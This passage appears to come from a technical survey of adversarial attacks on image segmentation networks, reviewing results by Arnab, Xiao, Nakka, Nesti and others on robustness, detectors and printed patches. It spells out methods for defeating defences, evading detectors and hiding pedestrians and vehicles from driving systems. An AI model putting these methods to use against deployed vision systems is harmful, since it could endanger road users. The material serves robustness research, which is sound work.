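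Comparing the 91.0% on FCN-8s with the 9.5% on PSPNet somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the first is pixel accuracy and the second is IoU, which counts small classes as much as large ones. Readers can't tell from these figures how many of PSPNet's pixels matched the target. Even so, an output that reproduced the false scene even moderately well would have scored far above 9.5%.

The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) adds that perturbations computed on different segmentation networks look different, and that two networks with similar outputs on a clean image can produce very different outputs after an attack. If each architecture responds to its own patterns, a pattern computed on one network can disrupt the features of another without producing the output the attacker intended. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), Mopuri and colleagues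 showed in 2018 that GD-UAP, which computes an untargeted universal perturbation without any training data, is effective against segmentation and depth estimation.

These results suggest that in 2017 an attacker without access to the victim network could sometimes ruin its segmentation, but mostly could not make it output a plausible false scene. Even ruining the segmentation required exact control of the colour values in the digital image. Metzen and colleagues chose universal perturbations partly because someone who alters a physical scene cannot know in advance what the camera will record, but they left attacks on physical scenes for later work.

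## Did architecture make segmentation harder to attack?

The universal perturbation that made FCN-8s output a false street ruined PSPNet's segmentation without producing that street. This difference doesn't show whether some designs better resist perturbations computed on themselves. Arnab and colleagues made the first broad comparison of designs, posted in 2017 and published in 2018. They found that processing an image at several scales, smoothing the labels with a conditional random field and randomly altering the input all seemed to protect a network. Most of the benefit disappeared when they adapted their attacks to each protection.

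### Eight designs under the same attacks

Arnab and colleagues compared eight networks. They tested FCN-8s, PSPNet and DilatedNet on both Pascal VOC (346 validation images) and Cityscapes (500). They tested DeepLab v2, SegNet and CRF-RNN only on Pascal VOC, and the lightweight networks E-Net and ICNet only on Cityscapes. They attacked each network with FGSM and an iterative version of it, which is PGD without a random start. They ran both attacks untargeted and also targeted at each pixel's least likely class.

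Because the networks differ in accuracy on clean images, Arnab and colleagues mainly report the IoU ratio, which is the mIoU under attack divided by the mIoU on clean images. Under the untargeted iterative attack at 8/255, PSPNet's mIoU fell from 75.9% to 7.8%, a ratio of 10%. However, a network can have a higher ratio than another and still be less accurate under attack. Under FGSM at 8/255, SegNet has a higher ratio than DeepLab v2 with VGG-16 (23% against 21%) but a lower mIoU (9.7% against 13.9%). The table therefore gives mIoU, on Pascal VOC at 8/255.

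| Network | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, targeted | Iterative | Iterative, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s, VGG-16 | 68.7% | 19.9% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| FCN-8s, ResNet-101 | 68.8% | 32.0% | 36.8% | 14.2% | 18.2% |
| DeepLab v2, VGG-16 | 66.9% | 13.9% | 7.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| DeepLab v2, ResNet-101 | 73.3% | 27.7% | 25.7% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| DeepLab v2, ResNet-101, multiscale | 73.9% | 39.2% | 31.1% | 20.9% | 15.5% |
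| PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 75.9% | 29.2% | 32.1% | 7.8% | 11.1% |

PSPNet is the most accurate network on clean images, but the multiscale version of DeepLab v2 beats it under three of the four attacks. Arnab and colleagues concluded that networks like DeepLab v2 were preferable where safety matters. But in their results, PSPNet does better than DeepLab v2 under the targeted single-step attack at 8/255 and above, and the older FCN-8s with ResNet-101 scores highest of all under both targeted attacks at 8/255.

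The PSPNet in this comparison was also less accurate than the original, scoring 79.0% on the test set compared with 85.4%. Arnab and colleagues had to retrain it because the published network had been trained on the validation images, and their single graphics processor could handle only one image at a time instead of 16. On Cityscapes, where they could use the published PSPNet, it was usually the most robust network, but that test did not include DeepLab v2.

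The choice of underlying classifier mattered as much as the segmentation design. FCN-8s scores almost the same on clean images with VGG-16 as with ResNet-101, but the ResNet version keeps 12 more points under FGSM and 4 more under the untargeted iterative attack. Arnab and colleagues credit ResNet's residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. The two classifiers also differ in depth and other respects, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those connections.

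Having more parameters did not by itself make a network more robust. Under the untargeted iterative attack at 8/255 on Cityscapes, E-Net, whose parameters take up 1.5 megabytes, kept an mIoU of 5.7%, while DilatedNet, with 341 times as many parameters, kept 5.1%. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, had found that small classifiers were the most vulnerable.

### Perturbations at the wrong scale

The multiscale version of DeepLab v2 runs the same network on the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size. It enlarges the three sets of scores to a common resolution and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. Using three scales adds only 0.6 points to mIoU on clean images but 11.5 points under FGSM at 8/255.

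Arnab and colleagues suspected that a perturbation computed at one scale is less effective at another, because a convolutional network responds differently to a pattern when it is enlarged or reduced. As an extreme example, if a perturbation adds 8/255 to one pixel and subtracts 8/255 from the next, alternating across the image, halving the image by averaging neighbouring pixels removes it completely.

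To test the idea, they computed perturbations on each scale separately and on all three together, then added them to the images given to other versions of the network. The table shows the IoU ratio under the targeted iterative attack at 8/255, with a column for each network used to compute the perturbation and a row for each network that received it.

| Network attacked | From 50% | From 75% | From 100% | From all three |
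|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLab v2 at 50% | 18.0% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 20.0% |
| DeepLab v2 at 75% | 99.5% | 17.9% | 89.9% | 20.4% |
| DeepLab v2 at 100% | 100.0% | 79.0% | 15.5% | 16.8% |
| DeepLab v2, multiscale | 99.6% | 90.2% | 91.9% | 21.5% |
| DeepLab v2, VGG-16 | 98.9% | 88.4% | 86.3% | 80.9% |
| FCN-8s, VGG-16 | 98.4% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| FCN-8s, ResNet-101 | 99.4% | 82.6% | 80.3% | 74.1% |

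A perturbation computed at 50% scale is harmless at full size, even though the network's weights are identical. A perturbation computed from all three scales does nearly as much damage at each scale as one made for that scale alone. It also transfers somewhat better to other networks, though those networks keep at least 74% of their clean mIoU.

The fourth row shows that most of the multiscale network's protection depends on the attacker considering only the full-size image. The network keeps 91.9% of its clean mIoU under that attack, but 21.5% when the attacker considers all three sizes. The single-scale network keeps 15.5% under an attack made for it, so the multiscale network's advantage shrinks to 6 points. The advantage is larger under the untargeted iterative attack, where the multiscale network keeps 29.2% and the single-scale network keeps 18.6%.

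FGSM perturbations transfer more easily than iterative ones. FGSM perturbations computed at 100% leave FCN-8s with VGG-16 only 65.8% of its clean mIoU, compared with 84.9% for the iterative ones in the table. FGSM uses the gradient only once, so it has less chance to adapt to the details of one network.

Arnab and colleagues got similar results with an FCN-8s that was trained at a single scale and combined three scales only when tested, so training at several scales does not explain the difference. Some of the researchers behind DAG had proposed defending image classifiers by resizing each image at random before classifying it. Arnab and colleagues predicted that an attack over several scales would defeat this defence, and other researchers soon confirmed it.

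### A conditional random field weakens the gradient

A conditional random field (CRF), such as the one that Noh and colleagues added to their deconvolution network, sets a penalty for every pair of pixels with different labels. For pixels $i$ and $j$ at positions $s_i$ and $s_j$ with colours $c_i$ and $c_j$, the penalty is

$$w_1 \exp\Big(-\frac{|s_i-s_j|^2}{\theta_\alpha}-\frac{|c_i-c_j|^2}{\theta_\beta}\Big) + w_2 \exp\Big(-\frac{|s_i-s_j|^2}{\theta_\gamma}\Big).$$

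It is largest for pixels that are close together and similar in colour. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set its strength, and the three values of $\theta$ set how far it reaches. Finding the best label map exactly would take too long, so the usual method, mean-field inference, approximates it. This method repeatedly updates each pixel's class probabilities using the network's scores and the current probabilities of the other pixels. CRF-RNN runs these updates in extra layers on top of FCN-8s. Every step is differentiable, so both the trainer and the attacker can backpropagate through these layers.

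CRF-RNN was markedly more robust than FCN-8s to both untargeted attacks. Robustness rose with the network's confidence. On clean images, the probability of the predicted class averaged 99.1% for CRF-RNN and 95.2% for FCN-8s. Mean-field inference raises confidence because a pixel's leading label gains probability from every similar neighbour that shares it. Arnab and colleagues also varied the reach of the CRF's penalty and found that more smoothing did not increase robustness, although adversarial perturbations resemble fine noise, whose effects a CRF might be expected to smooth out.

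High confidence at correctly classified pixels shrinks their cross-entropy gradients. With respect to the logit of the correct class, the derivative of a pixel's loss is $p_{y_i,i} - 1$, which is −0.05 at a probability of 0.95 and −0.001 at 0.999. FGSM uses only the sign of the total gradient, so the shrinkage matters because it is larger at some pixels than at others. Suppose 1,000 pixels are correct with a probability of 0.95, and 10 are already wrong, with a probability of 0.01 for the correct class. If each pixel is weighted by the size of its derivative, the correct pixels have a combined weight of 50 and the wrong ones 9.9. If the CRF raises the probability at the correct pixels to 0.999, their combined weight falls to 1. The total gradient is then determined mostly by the 10 wrong pixels, where the attack has nothing left to gain.

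A targeted attack avoids the problem because it uses the probability $p_{t_i,i}$ of the least likely class, which is near zero at every pixel, so the derivative $p_{t_i,i} - 1$ is close to −1 however confident the network is. Under the targeted attacks, CRF-RNN was no more robust than FCN-8s. An untargeted attacker can also bypass the CRF by computing the perturbation on FCN-8s and feeding the perturbed image to CRF-RNN. With FGSM, this was more effective than using CRF-RNN's own gradient.

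A perturbation from another network should not normally do more damage than a white-box one. When it does, the likely cause is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient less useful to an attacker but damaging perturbations still exist. Arnab and colleagues compare the CRF to defensive distillation, a training method that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues had proposed for classifiers. Like the CRF, distillation makes a network more confident and its gradients smaller, and other researchers had already broken it. The CRF does also make the segmentation more accurate. Adding a CRF to DeepLab v2 as a separate final step gave the same pattern, so the pattern does not depend on training the CRF together with the network.

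### Averaging over random transformations

If changing the scale weakens a perturbation, other changes to the image might do the same. Arnab and colleagues tried four on the multiscale DeepLab v2, each with a random strength:

- JPEG compression at a quality between 50% and 100%
- Gaussian blur with a width of up to 2 pixels
- random shifts of up to 30 units in each pixel's hue, saturation and brightness
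- conversion to greyscale with a random mix of the three colours.

None of the defenses changed the mIoU on clean images by more than about 2%, but all of them weakened the targeted iterative attack. At a perturbation size of 8/255, JPEG compression raised the mIoU under this attack from 15.5% to 47.7%.

That attacker did not know about the transformation. Arnab and colleagues point to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, by which a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. The defender here has no key except the random numbers, and the attacker can average over those. At each step, the attacker draws ten random versions $T_1, \dots, T_{10}$ of the transformation, computes the gradient through each of them and follows the average:

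$$x^{(n+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(n)} - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10} \nabla_x L\big(\theta, T_m(x^{(n)}), t\big)\Big)\Big)$$

JPEG compression rounds numbers, so it has no useful derivative. Arnab and colleagues compressed the image normally in the forward pass but computed the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. The table gives the mIoU at 8/255.

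| Transformation | Ordinary attack | Attack averaged over the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 47.7% | 19.7% |
| Gaussian blur | 43.5% | 18.4% |
| Colour shifts | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Greyscale | 25.2% | 13.6% |

Without a transformation, the ordinary attack left 15.5%, so compression and blur still help by 3 or 4 points, but the other two no longer help. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used the same kind of averaging at about the same time to break several defences for image classifiers.

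A defender could try keeping the choice of transformation secret. This would work against some attackers, since a perturbation averaged over JPEG compression leaves 50.0% when the defender uses greyscale instead. But a perturbation averaged over greyscale leaves only 17.4% against compression, 22.4% against blur and 16.3% against colour shifts. The reason greyscale perturbations transfer so well is unknown.

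### Ten steps

Arnab and colleagues set the number of steps with a rule from earlier work on classifiers. The number is the smaller of $\varepsilon + 4$ and $1.25\varepsilon$ rounded up, where $\varepsilon$ is the budget in units of 1/255. At 8/255 this gives 10 steps. At 0.25/255 and 0.5/255 it gives one step, so the untargeted "iterative" attack is identical to FGSM, and the reported scores for the two are the same. Matyasko and colleagues used 300 steps for every attack in their 2026 tests, with a method that adjusts the step size when progress stalls.

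The 2017 results suggest that 10 steps were too few. The targeted iterative attack left DeepLab v2 at full size with 15.5% of its clean mIoU, but when Arnab and colleagues computed the perturbation on a multiscale version that averages three sets of scores, it left the same full-size network with only 9.6%. A perturbation averaged over JPEG compression reduced the multiscale network to 11.6% on uncompressed images, while the attack designed for that case left 15.5%. On Cityscapes, one step of FGSM at 8/255 left ICNet with 4.5%, while ten steps of the iterative version left 7.6%.

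Arnab and colleagues thought the Cityscapes result might be a property of the dataset. But the iterative attack could have produced the FGSM perturbation, so it could have done at least as much damage. It may have stopped too early or raised the cross-entropy in a way that did little to lower mIoU. Either way, the reported scores are higher than the networks' worst-case scores.

This weakens the ranking of the architectures most. More attack steps might reduce one network's score much further than another's, as they did with the upsampling kernels, where the large kernels lost almost all of their lead. The advice to prefer DeepLab v2 for safety and the 6-point advantage of multiscale processing under a white-box attack both depend on such differences. The results in which an attack succeeded, including the failure of the random transformations and the ways around the CRF, are more reliable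 because a stronger attack could only reinforce them. The effect of more steps on transfer between scales is harder to predict, since the iterative perturbations already transferred worse than single-step ones.

According to Matyasko and colleagues, weak early attacks created a "mistaken belief" that segmentation networks are inherently more robust than classifiers. Later re-tests also lowered many of the scores of adversarially trained networks.

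### Consistency between overlapping crops

Because perturbations are fragile, a defender can try to detect attacks instead of restoring the correct labels. The defender checks whether the labels change when the image is processed differently, and rejects the image if they do. Xiao, Deng and colleagues did this with overlapping crops in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018).

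Their detector picks a random 512 × 512 crop and a second one shifted by 32 to 64 pixels in both directions, so the two share 77% to 88% of their area. The network segments each crop separately. The detector computes the mIoU between the two sets of labels in the shared area, repeats this for several random pairs and averages the results. If the average is below a threshold set on clean images, the detector reports an attack.

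When a network segments two overlapping crops of a clean image, the labels in the overlap mostly agree, with some differences at the edges of objects. Under attack they often disagree, because the attacker optimised the perturbation for the whole image and each crop contains only part of it. In a network made only of local layers, a pixel's label cannot change if its receptive field lies inside both crops and the crops are offset by a multiple of the stride. The disagreement must therefore come from labels that depend on pixels outside a crop, or from offsets that are not a multiple of the stride.

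Xiao and colleagues tested the detector on DAG and Houdini attacks whose target maps were unrelated to the scene, such as a picture of Hello Kitty or a single class everywhere. On BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, they also used a real street without cars as a target. They measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%.

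For comparison, they built a simpler detector that blurs the image and checks whether the labels change. They then attacked both detectors with full knowledge of how each one works. To attack the blur detector, the attacker adds the blur to the network as an extra layer. To attack the crop detector, the attacker draws random crops at every step and adds their gradients to that of the whole image, so that each crop's labels also move towards the matching part of the target. The table shows the AUC on BDD100K for a dilated residual network, first for the ordinary attack and then for the informed one.

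| Detector | DAG, street without cars | DAG, Hello Kitty | Houdini, street without cars | Houdini, Hello Kitty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong blur | 100%, then 8% | 100%, then 84% | 100%, then 0% | 100%, then 36% |
| 1 pair of crops | 98%, then 89% | 100%, then 99% | 99%, then 89% | 99%, then 99% |
| 5 pairs of crops | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% |
| 50 pairs of crops | 100%, then 99% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 99% | 100%, then 100% |

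The blur detector failed in the same way as the random transformations of Arnab and colleagues. An AUC of 0% means the attacked images were always more stable under blurring than the clean ones. The crop detector held up. Its lowest AUC with 50 pairs was 93%, on a second network. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible crops, which is too large for the attacker to cover.

The informed attack had a generous budget of about 300 steps and a typical change of about 15/255 per colour value. But it was only one attack, run by the researchers who had designed the detector. It pushed each crop towards the target map rather than directly towards agreement with the other crops, and a different objective might have worked better.

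The choice of targets also matters. Maag and Fischer (2023), in *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation*, object that Xiao and colleagues tested only attacks that impose an unrelated map. An attack that hides a few pedestrians leaves most labels unchanged and might produce much less disagreement. Maag and Fischer also consider the method computationally demanding. For a full Cityscapes image of 2048 × 1024 pixels, 50 pairs of crops contain 12.5 times as many pixels as the image, though five pairs contain only 1.25 times as many.

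Xiao and colleagues also trained three copies of the same network from different initial weights and found that perturbations rarely transferred between them. In the DAG experiment, perturbations transferred well between two FCNs based on VGG-16 that probably started from the same published weights. This contrast suggests that shared initial weights mattered more than shared architecture. However, the two tests measured different things, since any wrong label counted as a success in the DAG experiment, while Xiao and colleagues checked whether the second network reproduced the Hello Kitty map.

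### Uncertainty in the output

Maag and Fischer looked for signs of an attack in a single run of the network. They measured the network's uncertainty at each pixel in three ways. The entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes, the variation ratio is one minus the highest probability, and the margin compares the two highest probabilities. Under the definitions in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation* (Maag, Resner and Fischer, 2024), a pixel with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, a variation ratio of 0.3 and a margin of 0.5.

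The detector averages each number over the image and also includes the average probability of every class, giving 22 features on Cityscapes, which has 19 classes. The simplest version thresholds the average entropy. Another is fitted to clean images and flags outliers. A third, a logistic regression, is trained on clean images and images under one weak attack (targeted FGSM at 2/255 in the 2024 study), then tested on all the other attacks.

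The 2024 study covers five networks and a wide range of attacks on Cityscapes, and reports an average detection accuracy of 89.36%. This is slightly optimistic, because Maag and colleagues chose the best of 40 thresholds for each result after seeing the scores. They also measured how many attacks the detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of clean images. A 5% false-alarm rate would still be a burden, since a camera recording 30 frames per second would produce about 90 false alarms a minute.

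Attacks that aim for the least likely class are the easiest to detect. They break the segmentation into many small regions with high uncertainty. Maag and Fischer also detected the universal perturbation that removes pedestrians with up to 96.89% accuracy, even though it changed few labels. But they computed it with a budget of about 25/255, two and a half times the 10/255 at which Metzen and colleagues had already hidden 92% of pedestrian pixels. A weaker perturbation might be harder to detect.

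The untargeted iterative attack does great damage but is hard to detect. It often makes the network divide the image into a few large regions and assign each a wrong class with high confidence. This is probably because the attack can keep increasing the cross-entropy at pixels that are already wrong, which makes it inefficient but also helps to conceal it. Detection was also weaker on the two transformers in the study.

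Neither study tested an attacker who knows of the detector. Maag and Fischer assume that it is "kept secret or not attacked", even if the attacker has full access to the segmentation network. Without that assumption, the features offer little resistance in principle. Apart from isolated jumps, each one varies smoothly with the network's probabilities, so an attacker can add a term to the loss that keeps it near its value on the clean image:

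$$L_{\text{attack}}(x+\delta) + \lambda \sum_{f} \big(f(x+\delta) - f(x)\big)^2$$

Here $L_{\text{attack}}$ is the loss the attacker wants to reduce, the sum runs over the 22 features $f$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. The gradient still takes only one backward pass, with no random crops to average over. An attacker could differentiate through the blur detector of Xiao and colleagues just as easily, and its AUC fell from 100% to 0% in the worst case. The 89.36% therefore does not show how well the uncertainty detector would do against an informed attacker.

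## Attacks through patches, distant regions and substitute models

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker can change every pixel in the image and knows the victim network's gradients. Someone trying to mislead a passing car can usually alter only a small part of the scene, often not the part they want mislabelled. They usually don't know the network's gradients either, so they may have to compute the adversarial pattern on a different network.

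### How a local change spreads

In a network made only of local layers, a changed pixel affects only the outputs whose receptive fields contain it, and its influence is usually much weaker near the edge of the field. For example, after ten one-dimensional convolutions with kernels of size 3, each output has a receptive field of 21 values. The central value reaches the output along 8,953 paths through the layers, while each of the two outermost values has only one path.

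Later designs passed information directly between distant parts of the image, because distant parts of a scene help to identify an object. PSPNet averages its features over the whole image and over the cells of several grids, then gives each position these averages along with its own features. If an attacker changes the features at 1% of the positions, the whole-image average shifts by only 1% of that change, but every position receives the shifted average.

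DANet uses attention, and PSANet a related mechanism. With attention, position $i$ receives a weighted average of the features $v_j$ at all positions:

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The network computes the scores $s_{ij}$ from the image, so an attacker can influence the weights as well as the features. With 100 positions and equal scores, each position has a weight of 1%. If the attacker raises the score of one position by 5, that position's weight grows to 60%.

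### Changing the road to hide the cars

Nakka and Salzmann (2020), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, tested whether perturbations travel along these routes. On Cityscapes, they changed only pixels of static classes, such as road, building and sky, and tried to change the labels the network predicted for people and vehicles. In the target map, they replaced those labels with the nearest background labels from the network's prediction, as Fischer and colleagues had done for pedestrians.

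Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 where the attacker may change the image and 0 elsewhere, and let $F$ be the set of pixels to relabel. With $t_i$ as the target label and $\hat{y}_i$ as the original prediction, the attack minimises

$$\sum_{i \in F} -\log p_{t_i,i}(x + m \odot \delta) \; + \; \sum_{i \notin F} -\log p_{\hat{y}_i,i}(x + m \odot \delta),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The attack is indirect because $m$ is zero everywhere in $F$. Nakka and Salzmann ran PGD for up to 100 steps and stopped early once 90% of the chosen pixels had their target labels, so a result of 90% is effectively the maximum.

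When the attack could change all static pixels with a budget of 2.55/255, it relabelled 85% of the chosen pixels in PSPNet and PSANet, 79% in DANet, 56% in DRN (a network with dilated convolutions) and 29% in an FCN. Nakka and Salzmann then allowed changes only beyond a certain distance from any person or vehicle in the 1024 × 512-pixel images. The next table gives the share of pixels that took the target label.

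| Network | Clean mIoU | No minimum distance | 50 pixels | 100 pixels | 150 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 66% | 64% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| DRN | 64% | 86% | 22% | 3% | 1% |
| DANet | 67% | 90% | 81% | 43% | 10% |
| PSPNet | 73% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 23% |
| PSANet | 72% | 90% | 71% | 65% | 47% |

FCN, DANet, PSPNet and PSANet are all built on the same kind of ResNet classifier, so the differences between them probably come from how they handle context. The test allowed each colour value to change by up to 127.5/255, or half the colour range. The results at long distances therefore show that distant pixels can influence a prediction, but such an attack could be plainly visible. A greater distance also leaves fewer pixels to change, which must account for some of the decline.

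Nakka and Salzmann conclude that more accurate networks are more sensitive to indirect attacks, but their figures suggest that sensitivity depends more on a network's use of context than on its accuracy. DANet is only one point more accurate than the FCN, and DRN is less accurate, yet both are much easier to attack from a distance.

### Small regions and fixed patches

To choose which part of the background to change, Nakka and Salzmann divided the static region into blocks of 120 × 60 pixels and added a penalty to the loss, $\lambda \sum_b \|\delta_b\|_2$, where $\delta_b$ is the perturbation in block $b$. The gradient of this penalty keeps a constant size as a block's perturbation shrinks, while that of a squared penalty would shrink too. The penalty therefore drives the perturbations in less useful blocks to zero. They then kept the blocks with the largest perturbations and computed the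 attack again within them.

When it could alter only 5% of the static pixels, the attack relabelled 44% of the chosen pixels in PSANet and 21% in both PSPNet and DANet, compared with 4.5% in DRN and 1% in the FCN. Nakka and Salzmann suggest that a small sticker could therefore make vehicles and people disappear from a network's output. But they computed each perturbation for a single image and added it directly to the colour values, so the experiment did not test a sticker.

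They also trained a universal patch, a single pattern placed in the centre of every image, to change as many labels as possible within a budget of 76.5/255. They computed the patch on 100 images and tested it on 400 others. The table shows the share of all pixels whose label changed.

| Share of image covered | FCN | DRN | DANet | PSPNet | PSANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 2% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 37% |
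| 2.3% | 4% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 60% |
| 4.0% | 9% | 14% | 15% | 27% | 70% |
| 9.0% | 18% | 28% | 42% | 83% | 90% |

The steep rise for PSPNet is consistent with its averaging over the image, since a small patch has little weight in the average. Attention does not fully explain the results, because DANet, which uses attention, resisted the smallest patch almost as well as the FCN did.

Results on local attacks also support Maag and Fischer's doubts about the crop detector of Xiao and colleagues. Nakka and Salzmann found that its AUC was 89% to 100% when the attack covered the whole image, but 50% to 59%, little better than guessing, when they hid people and vehicles by changing a few blocks. Their own detector, which looks for unusual features inside the network, scored 87% to 100% on the same local attacks, though these were not designed to evade it.

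A single local attack can also miss many vulnerable pixels. In *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions*, Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues (2026) repeat the attack on the same region, each time targeting only pixels that the network still labelled correctly under every earlier attempt. In their example, the first attack made the network mislabel only some of the car pixels, and the second and third reached more. They count a pixel as vulnerable if any attempt succeeds. This gives a better estimate of each pixel's worst case, but it does not measure the damage from any one perturbation. Among the 14 networks they tested, transformers, which use attention throughout, were highly vulnerable to local attacks, and convolutional networks were less so.

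### Patches on billboards

A printed patch must work from many distances and angles, and in changing light. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues tested this in three stages, with patches pasted into photographs, shown on simulated billboards and printed on a poster.

They first changed the loss. The labels on the patch itself are of no interest to the attacker, so they left those pixels out. They divided the remaining pixels into a set $C$ that the network still labels correctly and a set $W$ that it already gets wrong. If $L_C$ and $L_W$ are the summed cross-entropies of the two sets, the patch moves in the direction

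$$\gamma\, \frac{\nabla_\delta L_C}{\|\nabla_\delta L_C\|_2} + (1-\gamma)\, \frac{\nabla_\delta L_W}{\|\nabla_\delta L_W\|_2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{|C|}{|C|+|W|}.$$

Dividing each gradient by its length prevents the pixels in $W$ from dominating just because their gradients are larger. When 80% of the pixels are still correct, they get 80% of the weight. As more labels change, more of the weight goes to making the existing errors more secure. Training a patch against ICNet under random transformations took about 25 passes over the training images with this loss. With ordinary cross-entropy, the attack was still slowly improving after 200 passes, or nearly six hours.

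The random transformations varied the patch's size and position and added noise. Training averages gradients over these transformations, the same method, called expectation over transformation (EOT), that defeated random compression and blur. For the CARLA simulator, Nesti and colleagues also built a scene-specific attack, which uses the known positions of the camera and the billboard to project the patch correctly into each training image.

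The next table shows by how many points a 300 × 150 pixel patch lowered mIoU, compared with a random patch of the same size. The figures are averages over ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three networks fast enough for driving. The last column also averages over three billboards.

| Patch | Pasted into Cityscapes photographs | On simulated billboards |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at a fixed position, no transformations | 19.3 | 0.4 |
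| Trained with EOT | 12.7 | 4.7 |
| Scene-specific | not tested | 5.7 |

The most damaging patch in the photographs had almost no effect in the simulator. The EOT patch kept a little over a third of its effect. This comparison is rough because a billboard's size in the image depends on its distance from the camera. The scene-specific results ranged from 2 to 13 points, depending on location.

For the printed test, Nesti and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a car's dashboard, trained an EOT patch on them against ICNet and printed it as a 1 × 2 metre poster. The poster changed the labels over a significant area around it, which a random poster did not, but distant labels stayed the same. The effect weakened as the camera moved away. They give example images but no mIoU for this test, so readers cannot calculate what percentage of the digital effect survived printing. *On the Real-World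 Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, a follow-up by Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, again found that the damage often stays near the patch.

Nesti and colleagues question whether such attacks matter in practice. Their evidence supports this doubt for the networks they tested in the simulator, but they left out PSPNet, the most vulnerable network, because it is too slow for driving. In the Cityscapes photographs, an EOT patch of 600 × 300 pixels reduced PSPNet's mIoU to 1%, compared with 67% for a random patch.

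Other patches go on or near the object they are meant to disguise, which is easier than changing labels at a distance. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) reports that a printed patch trained in simulation made a network label a real cylinder as a cube. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024) disguises patches as manhole covers and tests them in simulation against networks for segmentation and depth estimation. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues, 2022) describes defences with guarantees against patches of limited size.

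### From a network to a vehicle

A vehicle may still drive correctly when a segmentation is wrong, because the planning software may not use the affected labels, later frames may correct them, or data from other sensors may contradict them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 come closer to testing a complete vehicle, but they attack other kinds of network.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test with a real car and a pedestrian who wore a patch printed on A4 paper. A phone inside the car filmed the approach at about 7 km/h, and the test measured how long an object detector failed to detect the pedestrian. The patch hid the pedestrian for longer than several competing patches. This shows that a printed patch can work over a series of real frames at low speed. The detector did not control the car, so the test did not measure effects on braking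 or steering.

*Off the Rails* (2026) examines planners, networks that turn camera images directly into a path for the car. On one recorded drive from the NAVSIM benchmark, a simulated patch succeeded against all four planners. A patch with a random texture also counted as a complete success against one of them, although it caused no additional collisions, so the success rate alone is a poor measure of danger. Over a larger set of drives, the planner GTRS-Dense lost at most 3.3% of its driving score to the patches, while digital attacks degraded its performance substantially. These experiments include the planning step that tests of segmentation networks omit, but they did not use a physical patch or vehicle.

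Only *Beyond Crash* (2026) tests a physical attack in a closed loop, where each steering decision changes the camera's next image. The small-scale test used a moving platform controlled by a driving model, with instructions to go straight. A phone screen showed patches for left, straight and right in a planned order, and the platform followed the entire sequence in both test environments. The result shows that a visible pattern can control a moving machine steered by a network's output, but not that it would control a vehicle that uses segmentation as one of several inputs.

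### Why perturbations transfer poorly

Most of the patches above were white-box attacks. An attacker who uses a substitute network, usually called a surrogate, depends on its gradients being similar to the victim's. If the victim's loss is equally sensitive to every colour value and the surrogate's gradient has the correct sign for 55% of them, an FGSM step helps the attack at 55% of the values and hurts it at 45%. To a first approximation, the step then has only 10% of its white-box effect.

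In segmentation, the surrogate's gradient is also a compromise between the conflicting image changes that would fool it at different pixels. That compromise depends on the surrogate's receptive fields and use of context, and a different one may work better against the victim model. Experiments in 2017 had already shown that perturbations transferred much better between networks built on the same classifier than between networks built on different ones.

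*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons. Different networks rely on different parts of the same image, so a perturbation can disrupt features the surrogate uses but miss those the victim uses. The victim can also use context to compensate for the perturbation. If the evidence for a motorcycle is weakened, the rider still suggests that one is there.

This can be reconciled with the finding that context makes networks easier to attack, because context passes on correct evidence as well as false evidence. A white-box attacker can make the surroundings misleading, whereas a transferred perturbation may leave them mostly intact. Song and colleagues removed the background and found that attacks succeeded more often. This only weakly supports their explanation, because removing the background also takes away information the network normally uses.

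### SegTrans

SegTrans keeps the surrogate from relying on the whole scene. At each step, it divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one randomly placed square of 32 × 32 pixels in each and sets everything else to black. It makes five such masks $m_1, \dots, m_5$ and increases the total loss,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} L\big(\theta_s,\; (x+\delta) \odot m_j,\; y\big),$$

where $\theta_s$ are the surrogate's parameters. The black areas contribute no gradient, so each mask changes the perturbation only inside its squares. On a 512 × 512 image the squares would cover 6.25% of the pixels, and new masks gradually cover the rest. The aim is a perturbation that damages local features directly and works without the particular context that the surrogate uses.

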